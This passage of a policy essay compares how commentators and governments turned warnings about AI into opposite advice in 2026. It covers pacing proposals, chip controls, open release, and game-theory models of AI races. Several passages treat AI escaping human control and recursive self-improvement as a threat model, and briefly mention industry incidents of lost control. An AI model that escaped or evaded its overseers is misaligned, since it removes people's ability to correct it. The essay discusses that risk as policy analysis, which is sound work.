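The plan was also vague about what counts as a slower pace. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point out that companies could define it by what models can do, by how much computing power goes to research, or by how they divide resources between running current models and building new ones. A company that moved computing power from experiments to customers would satisfy a limit on computing power for research, but might still cross a dangerous capability threshold if its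 AI researchers became more efficient.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that AI can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever stopped believing this. Much of his disagreement with Sanders is therefore about whether careful companies can control superintelligence. Hubinger had just said that his own company did not yet know how to do this.

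### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepted that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely and believed that Amodei was sincere, but he objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He argued that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise it whenever it became inconvenient. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

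Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. If they earn much less than the Anthropic employees they work beside, who have the same skills, many will eventually apply for jobs there. If people invested in Anthropic pay them as much as its staff earn, they are not independent. He thought the likely result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain the energy company Enron. He preferred aggressive enforcement by an existing regulator, the Federal Trade Commission.

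Karpf was less fair about Amodei's attitude to government. In the September essay, Amodei had already asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, and in the November sequel he included them in a proposed law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him insisting that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies which comply should remain liable for harm. A company that wanted only rules it could control would be unlikely to ask for either. Karpf's question about the evaluators' pay remains open, though a law could settle it by having the government employ them or charge the companies a fee.

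Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the danger of extinction very seriously, liked much of the proposed law but not Anthropic's reason for staying ahead. Amodei calls that reason a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company makes good safety practices attractive and its rivals copy them. He admits that a leading company also speeds up the field, and that a company can have some of this influence without leading. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic could slow down somewhat and keep much of its influence.

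The same distrust of regulation written with the companies' help led Jake Gold, a software entrepreneur, to support open release. In *An open letter to Dario* (2026), he proposed a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Under that law, Anthropic would have had to publish Fable's weights on the day it went on sale. Gold argued that only the leading labs understand the technology well enough to write detailed rules, so any other regulation will end up protecting them from competitors.

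Gold claimed that this law would slow frontier AI but did not explain how. The most likely mechanism is Dean Ball's, that open weights discourage investment in training. Even then, the law exempts models that a company uses only internally. Gold wrote that there was nothing in it "to game or dodge", but a company could keep its strongest model to itself and use it for research, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen. The law would also give Chinese labs every published American advance, so it is incompatible with the lead that Amodei wants to keep.

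### Slowing down without losing the lead

In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) writes that he often heard the same argument when he talked to people about AI safety. The argument was that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't slow down. People who reason this way accept Coxon's warning in full and still end up with the policy he resigned over. Thompson noticed that many of them began by admitting they were not experts on China.

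Amodei replaced the claim that America cannot slow down alone with a limit on how much it can. He based that limit on the danger of a Chinese lead, which is usually given as a reason to race. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports his argument that companies in democracies can slow down by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, but that those projects could pull ahead if the companies slow by more. Amodei also agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Earlier that week, Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026).

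The limit is hard to reconcile with the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. Barry estimated that Chinese models were six to seven months behind, but that estimate covers only open models and cyber skills. If the overall lead is seven months and American companies delay a critical capability by 12, Chinese labs working at an unchanged speed would reach it five months before them. Even a seven-month delay would use up the whole lead, yet Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice it.

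Both of his statements can be true only if China slows down too, so the essay repeats his request to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China. Anthropic thought tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, almost exactly the extra time he wanted. But, as with the global testing he proposed in July, the controls make Beijing less willing to sign the agreement his plan also needs.

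Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and judges arguments by the standards of competitive debate, agreed that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he accused Amodei of contradicting himself. Amodei fears in his general writing about AI that it will escape human control, but according to Bauschard, he assumes in his writing about China that the same systems will keep obeying the state.

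The passage that Bauschard quotes does not quite support this, because Amodei considered both possibilities. He wrote that Chinese projects will run the risk of losing control, and that "even if they avoid those risks" they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with drones. The weaker part of the passage is his claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" the risks that Chinese ones will run. In the same essay he reported that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If American labs can't reliably control their systems either, a Chinese lead adds less to the danger than he suggests.

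Bauschard also asked what it means to lead. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and engineers, and drones need all of these. A lead matters if one side can do something that the other cannot detect, counter or recover from. This is a serious problem for Amodei, because companies can't slow down "by the amount of the lead" unless someone can measure the lead in months. Bauschard added that an overwhelming American lead might tempt Beijing to move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the lead became permanent. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues had predicted a similar response.

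Amodei returned to the subject of China in the sequel. In Mowshowitz's summary, he replied that America has other ways to restrain China, that worries about China have to be weighed against safety, and that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He backed three bills to restrain China, known as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. His reply is convincing for modest precautions, such as testing a model for an extra month, but less so for a delay of one or two years, which by his own standard would be safe only with strict controls or Chinese consent.

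A better reply is that Chinese labs learn partly from American ones, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the American lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay. How much less is unknown, and the effect would fade if Chinese labs automated their own research. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*.

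### Whether a frightened China would slow down

Chinese officials rejected Amodei's essay within two days. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China's commerce ministry treated it as proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

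The officials did not deny that AI is dangerous. The head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, and Guo said that all parties should work together. The officials objected to the policies Amodei proposed in response to the danger, and they described those policies accurately. Xiang Ligang, one of three researchers the Global Times quoted, said that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American organisation, raised the difficulty more neutrally. If Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

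Smith wrote that people who want AI to be safe need to make China "properly scared". His proposal assumes that a government that believed in the danger would restrain its own companies without an American threat or bribe. This assumption has some support from Leicht and Singer, who judged that Beijing's refusal to slow down probably reflected geopolitics and might change as Chinese companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models.

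In mid-November Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. But the journal did not call for slowing down. Aschenbrenner expected fear to set off a Chinese crash programme instead. His prediction and Smith's hope differ over whether the Party would be more afraid of losing control of AI or of losing to America. A campaign to scare Beijing would have to convey the danger of uncontrolled AI without advertising how powerful AI could be under control, and American politicians usually talk about both.

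By 20 November Smith was increasingly sceptical that self-improvement and pacing were the right things to discuss, as he wrote in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). He had also published a guest article by the writer Ramez Naam, who argued that an intelligence explosion, a runaway form of self-improvement, is not imminent.

### Washington and the United Nations

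President Trump at first rejected the warning. On 13 September he played down calls to slow AI, saying America led China and "whoever wins AI, wins", ABC News reported. The next day he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. He then moved some way towards accepting that there was a danger. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told reporters he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters.

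The administration also began taking steps Amodei had asked for. He welcomed a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House set up around President Xi's visit in September. He also wrote that a White House agreement with the industry advocated measures similar to the embedded evaluators he had asked for. On 20 November, after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "some joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs, who found few further details in China's account.

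Earlier that month, Bessent had described what the two governments were discussing. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), they would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and tell each other about serious incidents. Neither side promised to slow down. The bridging premise is that rivals can share information that prevents accidents while still competing to lead. This requires much less trust than Amodei's global step, because neither country gives up anything that would help it win. That also means the dialogue does little about the danger in the July letter, since a country can report every incident promptly and still automate its AI research as fast as possible.

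UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for more on 23 November, when he called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. His proposal assumes that Washington and Beijing would let an outside body examine their most valuable technology. Bessent's dialogue doesn't require this, because it leaves each government to supervise its own companies.

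### The uses compared

Trump rejected the danger, so his "hoax" remark is not a case of redirection. Naam is a partial case because he disputed how soon an intelligence explosion might come. Karpf and Bauschard mainly argued openly against Amodei's reasoning. Some premises in the table are stated outright, and others are implied by the policy.

| User | Danger accepted | Premise added | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
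| Employees, in *Pacing the Frontier* | AI research outruns human control | Nobody will slow down alone, and the tools for slowing together don't exist | US support for developing the tools |
| Coxon | Superintelligence could kill everyone | Companies should not decide alone | Possibly a temporary ban on improving models |
| Sanders | Superintelligence is too dangerous to build | A national ban helps even if others continue | A ban with prison sentences |
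| Amodei | Loss of control and a Chinese lead | Chip controls can buy time for safety | Slower progress, outside evaluators, chip controls and talks with China |
| Karpf | A commercial race makes serious harm likelier | Companies shape rules to suit themselves | Government enforcement |
| Gold | Takes Amodei's concern as given | Other regulation protects large companies | Compulsory open release |
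| Smith | AI might escape human control | A frightened Beijing would restrain its labs | Persuading China of the danger |
| Bauschard | AI might escape human control | A very large lead could provoke conflict | Matching China without seeking dominance |
| Chinese officials | AI security risks | American controls are meant to contain China | Joint governance without containment |
| Trump, September | None | Whoever wins AI, wins | Racing |
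| Trump, November | Some risk | Safety rules must not leave America far behind | Limited guardrails, some shared with China |
| Bessent | Shared risks and a Chinese lead | Rivals can exchange safety information while competing | Dialogue without a slowdown |
| Guterres | Risks to all countries | States will accept independent oversight | A global framework within a year |

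## Which missing premises turn the same danger into opposite advice?

Sanders, Amodei and Bessent all thought that advanced AI was dangerous, but their policies ranged from a ban with prison sentences to a dialogue without a slowdown. Several researchers have used game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to model how people can agree about a danger and still reach such different conclusions. The example below shows this using arithmetic with invented numbers, and is simpler than any of those models.

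### Two states and a race

Suppose two states can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. Each values its own lead at 100, joint restraint at 80, its rival's lead at 20, and a catastrophe such as loss of control at 0. If only one state races, catastrophe has probability q. If both race, they have less time for safety, and the probability rises to p. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each is equally likely to lead, so each expects 60, the average of 100 and 20.

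A state that races alone therefore expects 100 × (1 − q), and its rival expects 20 × (1 − q). If both race, each expects 60 × (1 − p).

| Assumptions | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1, p = 0.3 | Race 90, hold back 80 | Race 42, hold back 18 | Always race |
| q = 0.3, p = 0.5 | Race 70, hold back 80 | Race 30, hold back 14 | Do as the rival does |
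| q = 0.3, p = 0.8 | Race 70, hold back 80 | Race 12, hold back 14 | Always hold back |
| q = 0.3, p = 0.8, rival's lead worth 0 | Race 70, hold back 80 | Race 10, hold back 0 | Do as the rival does |

When the risks are 10 and 30 per cent, each state does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. Both states race and expect 42, although they could have had 80 by holding back together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and people usually have something like it in mind when they say that America can't slow down because China won't.

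With risks of 30 and 50 per cent, a state prefers to hold back as long as its rival does, because 80 is better than 70. If its rival races, it still prefers to race too. This is a trust dilemma. Joint restraint and a two-sided race are both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone. Racing against a restrained rival stops being worthwhile once q passes 0.2.

If a two-sided race would end in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, a state does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. A state that joins its rival's race gets an even chance of leading, but it raises the risk of catastrophe from 30 to 80 per cent, and its expected value falls from 14 to 12.

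The bottom row keeps the same probabilities but lowers the value of a rival's lead from 20 to 0. A state facing a racer now expects a payoff of 0 if it holds back and 10 if it races, so it should race too, even though the danger is unchanged. Any value below about 17 for a rival's lead has the same effect. Two officials could therefore agree on every probability and still give opposite advice if one values a rival's lead at 20 and the other at 15.

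People have disagreed about this value by much more than that. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity with a first atomic test that might destroy the atmosphere. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" reversed that ranking, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in an AI race might reason that way again.

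The advice also depends on the value of joint restraint. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure diseases might value joint restraint at 60 instead of 80, because delay postpones the cures. With risks of 30 and 50 per cent, that person should always race, since racing at 70 is now better than joint restraint at 60.

The example also shows how much Aschenbrenner's case depends on his view of China. He argued that a country far ahead has room to be careful and that a country in a close race doesn't, which implies a low q and a high p. If q is 0.1 and p is 0.8, a state does better by racing against a restrained rival, by 90 to 80, but better by holding back against a rival that races, by 18 to 12. So if China is bound to compete, his account of the danger is by itself a reason for America not to race. Racing is then better only if a Chinese lead is worth less than 12.5. He could answer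 that America would probably win by a wide margin even if China tried hard, so the even odds in the example are wrong. That is a further premise, and the short gap between American and Chinese models in 2026 counts against it.

### What verification changes

Verification means checking whether the other side is keeping an agreement. It is most useful in a trust dilemma, where a state wants to hold back but fears that its rival won't. With risks of 30 and 50 per cent, holding back gains a state 10 if its rival does the same and loses it 16 if the rival races. The state should hold back if it is at least 62 per cent sure that its rival will too (16 divided by 26). Inspectors only need to provide enough evidence to raise its confidence to that level.

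Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still be enough. In their example, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. With those values, a state needs to be only about 11 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. The figure is low because 10 is so much larger than 1, and that gap reflects their judgement of how bad a race would be. Their printed table fits this description only if the column player's number comes first. If the row player's number comes first, as is usual, the row player should hold back whatever its rival does, and there is no dilemma about trust.

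In a prisoner's dilemma, knowing that a rival is holding back today doesn't give a state a reason to do the same, because it still does better by racing. Verification helps only if it exposes cheating early enough for the other state to respond. The cheater then ends up in a two-sided race worth 42, instead of leading alone with 90, and would have done better to keep the agreement. Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties applies here, because if a lead of a few months is decisive, inspectors may discover the cheating too late.

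The alternative is to punish the cheater. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty worth more than 10 makes joint restraint stable. Dung suggests severe economic sanctions as a starting point but finds few concrete proposals for enforcement. Sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten, would also make racing alone less attractive. Dung doubts this deterrent could last, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers make progress without large data centres that a rival can attack.

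Inspection can also help a state's enemy, because inspectors must see enough to confirm that the state is complying. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this conflict between transparency and security explains why arms control is rare. The conflict is worst when a technology's civilian and military versions look alike and armies and businesses use it everywhere. Katzke and Futerman therefore don't expect arms control to work for AI in general, but they think it could work for superintelligence, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres that satellites can observe.

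### What the published models assume

In the example, the danger is a fixed number that each state takes into account. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models a danger that depends on the competitors' own choices. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, as in the bottom row of the table.

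The researchers then looked for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team wants to change alone. Suppose there are n teams, and they know that capabilities range from 0 to μ but not their own capability or anyone else's. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), with s capped at 1.

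With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and disaster follows half the time. With five teams, it follows 80 per cent of the time. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, both choose full safety and the danger disappears. So in this model, treating a rival's victory as intolerable both justifies taking a risk and makes that risk larger.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can be harmful. If the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leading team that sees a close rival takes less care over safety to stay ahead. Inspectors should therefore report whether a state is complying without revealing how close it is to building the AI, though this may be difficult. The model's weakest assumption is that somebody always builds the AI. It can be used to argue for fewer or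 friendlier teams, but not to assess an agreement not to build.

Katzke and Futerman add that option. They accept, as supporters of racing do, that the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and put their own survival first, but they argue that a race would be self-defeating. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they think it would give a rival reason to attack the leading project before it succeeds. A state could escape this danger only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, if it could hide its progress from them, or if they thought they might still win. But they would think so only in a close race, where the leading state would not have enough of a lead to take time for safety.

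Katzke and Futerman argue that even a state that won the race and kept control of its system might regret it, because the few people in command of the system could overpower their fellow citizens. This possibility lowers the value of a state's own lead. If the lead is worth 60 instead of 100, risks of 10 and 30 per cent produce a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone now brings 54, less than the 80 from joint restraint.

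The paper's weakest assumption is that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI. That was plausible in December 2024. In 2026 the companies that believed they were close to automating AI research were also selling models to the public, and the same data centre can do both kinds of work. Katzke and Futerman admit that control would become harder if developers could train models across many sites or with much less computing power.

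Dung starts with a prisoner's dilemma and revises it in three steps. The payoffs, of which only the order matters, start at 3 for joint restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for a two-sided race and 0 for holding back alone. The catastrophic risks of a race lower the payoff of a two-sided race from 2 to 1. Doubts about whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3. The benefits of cooperation then raise the payoff of joint restraint from 3 to 5, which makes the game a trust dilemma.

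Racing remains the dominant choice even when the value of a two-sided race is lowered, because 1 is still better than 0. The premises that change the advice are scepticism about a decisive advantage and optimism about cooperation. Someone who accepts all of Dung's warnings about catastrophe but neither of these premises should still race. The optimism about cooperation is the weaker premise, because it assumes that states can make a working agreement, which is largely what supporters of racing deny. Dung takes no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. Dung replies that no rival is certain to race, and that restraint makes a rival less likely to do so.

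One reason Dung gives for the danger of speed is that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety work before the next one arrives. Companies that plan to use AI to help make AI safe would therefore have less of that help at every stage.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe must be before a moratorium serves a state's own interest. A state can pause, with no risk of catastrophe, or race, with a 15 per cent risk if it wins. The harm from a catastrophe, C, is expressed as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. In this model, two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest face a prisoner's dilemma, or something close to it, if C is below about 1.6. They face a trust dilemma if C is between 1.6 and 8.9, and above 8.9 each should pause whatever the other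 does. If the outcome of the race is more uncertain, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is less likely to bring victory.

When one state is well ahead, Roussel and colleagues find a further possibility that they call "subversion". The leader pauses because its lead is large enough to allow it, and the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. This resembles Amodei's fear about China. The same danger can therefore justify different policies for two states that share the same views and differ only in which one is ahead.

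The weakest assumption in the mathematics is that two states that pause still build superintelligence, with perfect safety, and one of them still wins. That is closer to Amodei's pacing than to the ban Sanders wants. The 15 per cent is also a rough choice. Roussel and colleagues based it on surveys of researchers, whose median estimate for human extinction was often about 5 per cent and who gave higher figures for a wider range of disasters. But those researchers were estimating how AI might turn out, not how much risk a race would add to a careful approach.

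Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence includes the Bletchley declaration, new safety institutes, and President Biden's order on reporting safety tests. Trump has since rescinded that order, so the trend is less steady than they suggest. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, their summary from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, they call it "a separate question" whether the conditions for a moratorium hold now.

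*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. It assumes that a race could lead to defeat, war or loss of control, and that China is not yet racing to superintelligence. It concludes that the United States should avoid provoking a race and should share what it learns about safety, since no state wants its rival to lose control. The United States did something similar when it gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The assumption about China is the weakest, because China's plans could change.

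Sharing safety methods could also backfire. In the two-state example, suppose that better methods reduce the risks from 30 and 50 per cent to 10 and 30 per cent. States that were already racing benefit, and their expected value rises from 30 to 42. But states that were holding back out of fear would now gain by racing alone, so both may end up racing, which would lower their expected value from 80 to 42. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft thesis, similarly found that more dangerous AI can sometimes lead to better results, because competitors respond by using less of it. This is a reason to combine shared research with an agreement, but a poor reason to keep safety methods secret while companies are already competing.

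The agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dung co-wrote three of them and two members of Roussel's team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Some support comes from RAND. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) found that adding accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. According to Roussel and colleagues, Abraham, Kavner and Moon, also at RAND, treat the choice in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* as depending on what states believe about the costs and timing of AGI, and on what they earn from AI on the way to it.

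### Release or restriction

The dispute over publishing model weights depends on different premises, but the arithmetic is similar. Suppose attackers would cause 100 units of loss if all of them had full access to a model. Publishing the weights helps only a share m of them, because the rest already have something as good. Defenders use the published model to prevent D units of loss. Publication therefore changes the total loss by 100m − D.

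The marginal risk is 100m, the loss that publication adds, and the offence-defence balance is how this compares with D, the loss that publication averts. If m is 0.1 and D is 20, publication adds 10 units of loss and averts 20, so the developer should publish. If m is 0.5 and D is still 20, publication adds 50 units and averts 20, so the developer should restrict the model. Restriction is also better if m is 0.1 and D is only 2. The model is equally capable in each case, so testing its capabilities cannot settle whether to publish it.

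Advocates of openness sometimes count everything defenders could do with a strong model as a benefit of publishing it. D should include only what defenders couldn't do unless the model were published. Anthropic's chosen defenders, for example, used Mythos Preview without anyone publishing its weights. Publication benefits defenders who would otherwise lack access, such as Hugging Face in July, when closed models blocked its requests. Since October, Anthropic's tiers of access for security professionals should have reduced such cases.

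In cybersecurity, m depends heavily on the date. GLM-5.3 gave many attackers new skills in August, and the cheap attacks on Firefox suggest that the share was large for some kinds of attack. If another company now published a model no stronger than GLM-5.3, it would add very little, because attackers can already download GLM-5.3. A model six months ahead of every open competitor could add much more.

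D is harder to estimate because it depends on how quickly organisations install fixes. Attackers can use a published model immediately, so a release might increase losses for six months and reduce them afterwards. Nobody has combined these effects into a single figure for cybersecurity, and Dung treats the balance there as unknown. The evidence for releasing a model is stronger when it adds little to those already available than when it is the first with a new skill.

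For biology, the public argument is mostly about D. If Amodei is right about how long a defence against an engineered virus would take, D is small for years after a release. Publication does harm once m exceeds 0.02 if D is 2, or 0.2 if D is 20. Advocates of restriction therefore need much less evidence about attackers in biology than in cybersecurity, but they still need some. Amodei did not estimate how many people could make a weapon only because of a release, and that number depends on how far a model's instructions can replace laboratory skill. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that analysts disagree about whether AI favours attackers, and calls for more research on how to give defenders the advantage.

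Uncertainty about m favours waiting, because nobody can withdraw published weights. Suppose D is 20 and m is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. Publication would then reduce losses by 10 or increase them by 30, an average increase of 10. A developer who waits and learns that m is 0.1 can still publish, having lost only the benefit of the intervening months, but a developer who has already published can do little on learning that m is 0.5. The advantage of waiting shrinks if a rival is about to publish a similar model.

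### What the calculations leave out

The models mostly give both states the same beliefs. Suppose instead that American leaders estimate the risks at 10 and 30 per cent, and Chinese leaders at 30 and 50. The Americans race whatever China does. The Chinese would prefer joint restraint, but race because the Americans do. Better inspection would not help, because each side already predicts the other correctly. Joint restraint would require changing the Americans' estimate or what they stand to gain.

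A race can also change beliefs and values. Dung argues that a state that starts racing may convince its rival that restraint was never possible. An analyst who treats the rival's conduct as fixed will miss this, and may recommend a race that would not otherwise have happened.

People within a state value different things, so an official who says that racing is in the national interest has already decided whose values count. Roussel and colleagues say their model omits domestic politics, and give the example of an American president whose party must win elections every few years. Such a president may value a visible lead before the next election more than a lower risk of catastrophe ten years later. A company's executives may care more about investors, and citizens who fear their own government may not want it to have a decisive advantage at all.

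The same applies to the losses in the release example. A hospital that can't update its systems and a security company with a large staff may agree on how many attackers a released model would equip, but the hospital suffers more of the harm and the company gets more of the benefit. Adding their losses together hides this difference, and a regulator would still have to decide how much harm to the hospital is acceptable.

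## What features make a risk argument easy to redirect?

An AI danger supports a particular policy only when combined with beliefs about rivals, attackers and values, and a warning is easier to redirect when it leaves more of those beliefs for the audience to supply. The pause letter specified what labs should stop and for how long, while the extinction statement said only that the risk should be a priority, so politicians with different plans could quote it.

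Seven features might explain why some warnings are easier to redirect:

- *No remedy.* The author describes a danger but recommends no policy definite enough to contradict.
- *Open actor.* The author doesn't say whose conduct creates the danger, so readers can fill in careless companies, terrorists or a rival country.
- *Danger as prize.* The power that makes the technology dangerous would also benefit whoever controls it.
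- *Undirected urgency.* The author wants action soon but doesn't say whether that means building faster or slower.
- *Inevitability.* The author writes that somebody will build the technology whatever anyone else does.
- *Ambiguous words.* The argument depends on a word, such as "safety" or "security", that readers understand differently.
- *Interested speaker.* The author would gain money or power from one of the policies under discussion.

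Most of these features are things the argument omits or leaves vague. But the claim that the technology is inevitable is half of the case for racing or for open release, because it rules out a world in which nobody has it. The claim that the dangerous technology is also a prize favours racing too. If superintelligence gave its owner nothing, neither state in the two-state example would have a reason to build it first.

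### What the audience fills in

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin separated the facts behind an argument, which he called data, from the warrant that justifies drawing a conclusion from them. *The Toulmin pattern*, a short guide from the British defence laboratory Dstl, lists three more parts. Backing gives the warrant its authority, a qualifier states how strongly the data support the conclusion, and a rebuttal describes when the warrant would not apply.

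Aschenbrenner's case for racing starts from the claim that superintelligence would be powerful and hard to control, and concludes that America needs a long lead. The bridging premise, or warrant, is that a country far ahead can delay for safety and still stay ahead. An obvious rebuttal is that the leader might not use its lead to delay. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that some people have taken the risk of misalignment itself as an argument for racing. They can do so only by relying on a warrant of this kind.

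A risk argument is easier to redirect when it omits its warrant, the assumption that connects the risk to a policy, because opponents can then supply their own instead of disputing the author's. The philosophical paper *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) gives an extreme example of a substitute warrant. It accepts that AI threatens humanity's existence but argues that, under certain assumptions, safety measures increase the danger. This would follow if, for example, AI were certain to fail eventually and safety measures only let it become more powerful before it did. The paper presents the argument as a challenge to examine assumptions about safety, and also explores replies.

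In *Framing*, the communication scholar Entman (1993) wrote that a frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy. American news during the Cold War often did all four. It presented a foreign civil war as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, their conduct as atheistic aggression, and American support for the other side as the remedy. But a frame need not do all four, so a warning can leave some of them out.

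The extinction statement does little more than define a problem. Coxon's first post also identified a cause, the conduct of OpenAI and Anthropic, and criticized it as irresponsible, but suggested no remedy. Someone who wanted to blame China could therefore do so without contradicting the statement, but would have to disagree with Coxon or at least change the subject.

Entman also noted that debates can leave out possible remedies. Before the Gulf War of 1991, he wrote, American leaders argued over whether to attack Iraq soon or try sanctions first, and hardly anyone proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Similarly, the claim that America can't slow down because China won't leaves out the option of both slowing down together. But Entman warned that finding a frame in a text doesn't show that it influenced readers, because they bring their own beliefs.

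### Who is in danger, and from whom

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the theory of securitisation, which *Against Aschenbrenner* applied to *Situational Awareness*. In this theory, a speaker succeeds only if the audience accepts that survival is at stake, whether or not the threat is real. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* suggests asking of any such claim, "Security for whom, from what, and by whom?"

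Someone may warn that AI is a threat without specifying who needs protection. If the audience thinks humanity does, joint restraint seems the natural response. If it thinks the United States does, a rival's AI looks like the threat and better American AI looks like the defence. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, warned that treating threats to humanity as matters of national security could make those threats worse.

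*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) coded 25 texts from government, technical organisations and the media to see how Americans answer these questions about AI. It found that technical organisations mostly described a danger to humanity, while Aschenbrenner described one to the "free world". Government texts differed sharply from each other. In President Biden's 2023 order on AI, 20 per cent of the coded passages concerned regulation and under 2 per cent militarisation. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, the figures were about 3 and 11 per cent, and the report referred to China 696 times.

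In these figures, an emphasis on adversaries goes with an emphasis on military responses, but the wording didn't necessarily produce the policy. A national security commission would probably write about adversaries and armies anyway. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute much of the difference to each institution's purpose.

They also found that protecting a nation can protect everyone else. If the US government makes companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies, terrorists will also find the weights harder to steal. They concluded that the choice of whom to protect matters less than how a speaker describes the threat and which measures follow. Naming an actor that the argument leaves unspecified therefore changes the reason for a policy more often than its effects.

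### Policies that were waiting for a problem

The political scientist John Kingdon explained why a warning may revive an old proposal instead of producing a new one. He described problems, policies and politics as three separate streams that occasionally come together in a "policy window". His opening example was the American health maintenance organisation, a prepaid health plan that Congress took up in the early 1970s. According to *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026), several solutions to health care problems were already circulating, but none seemed to fit.
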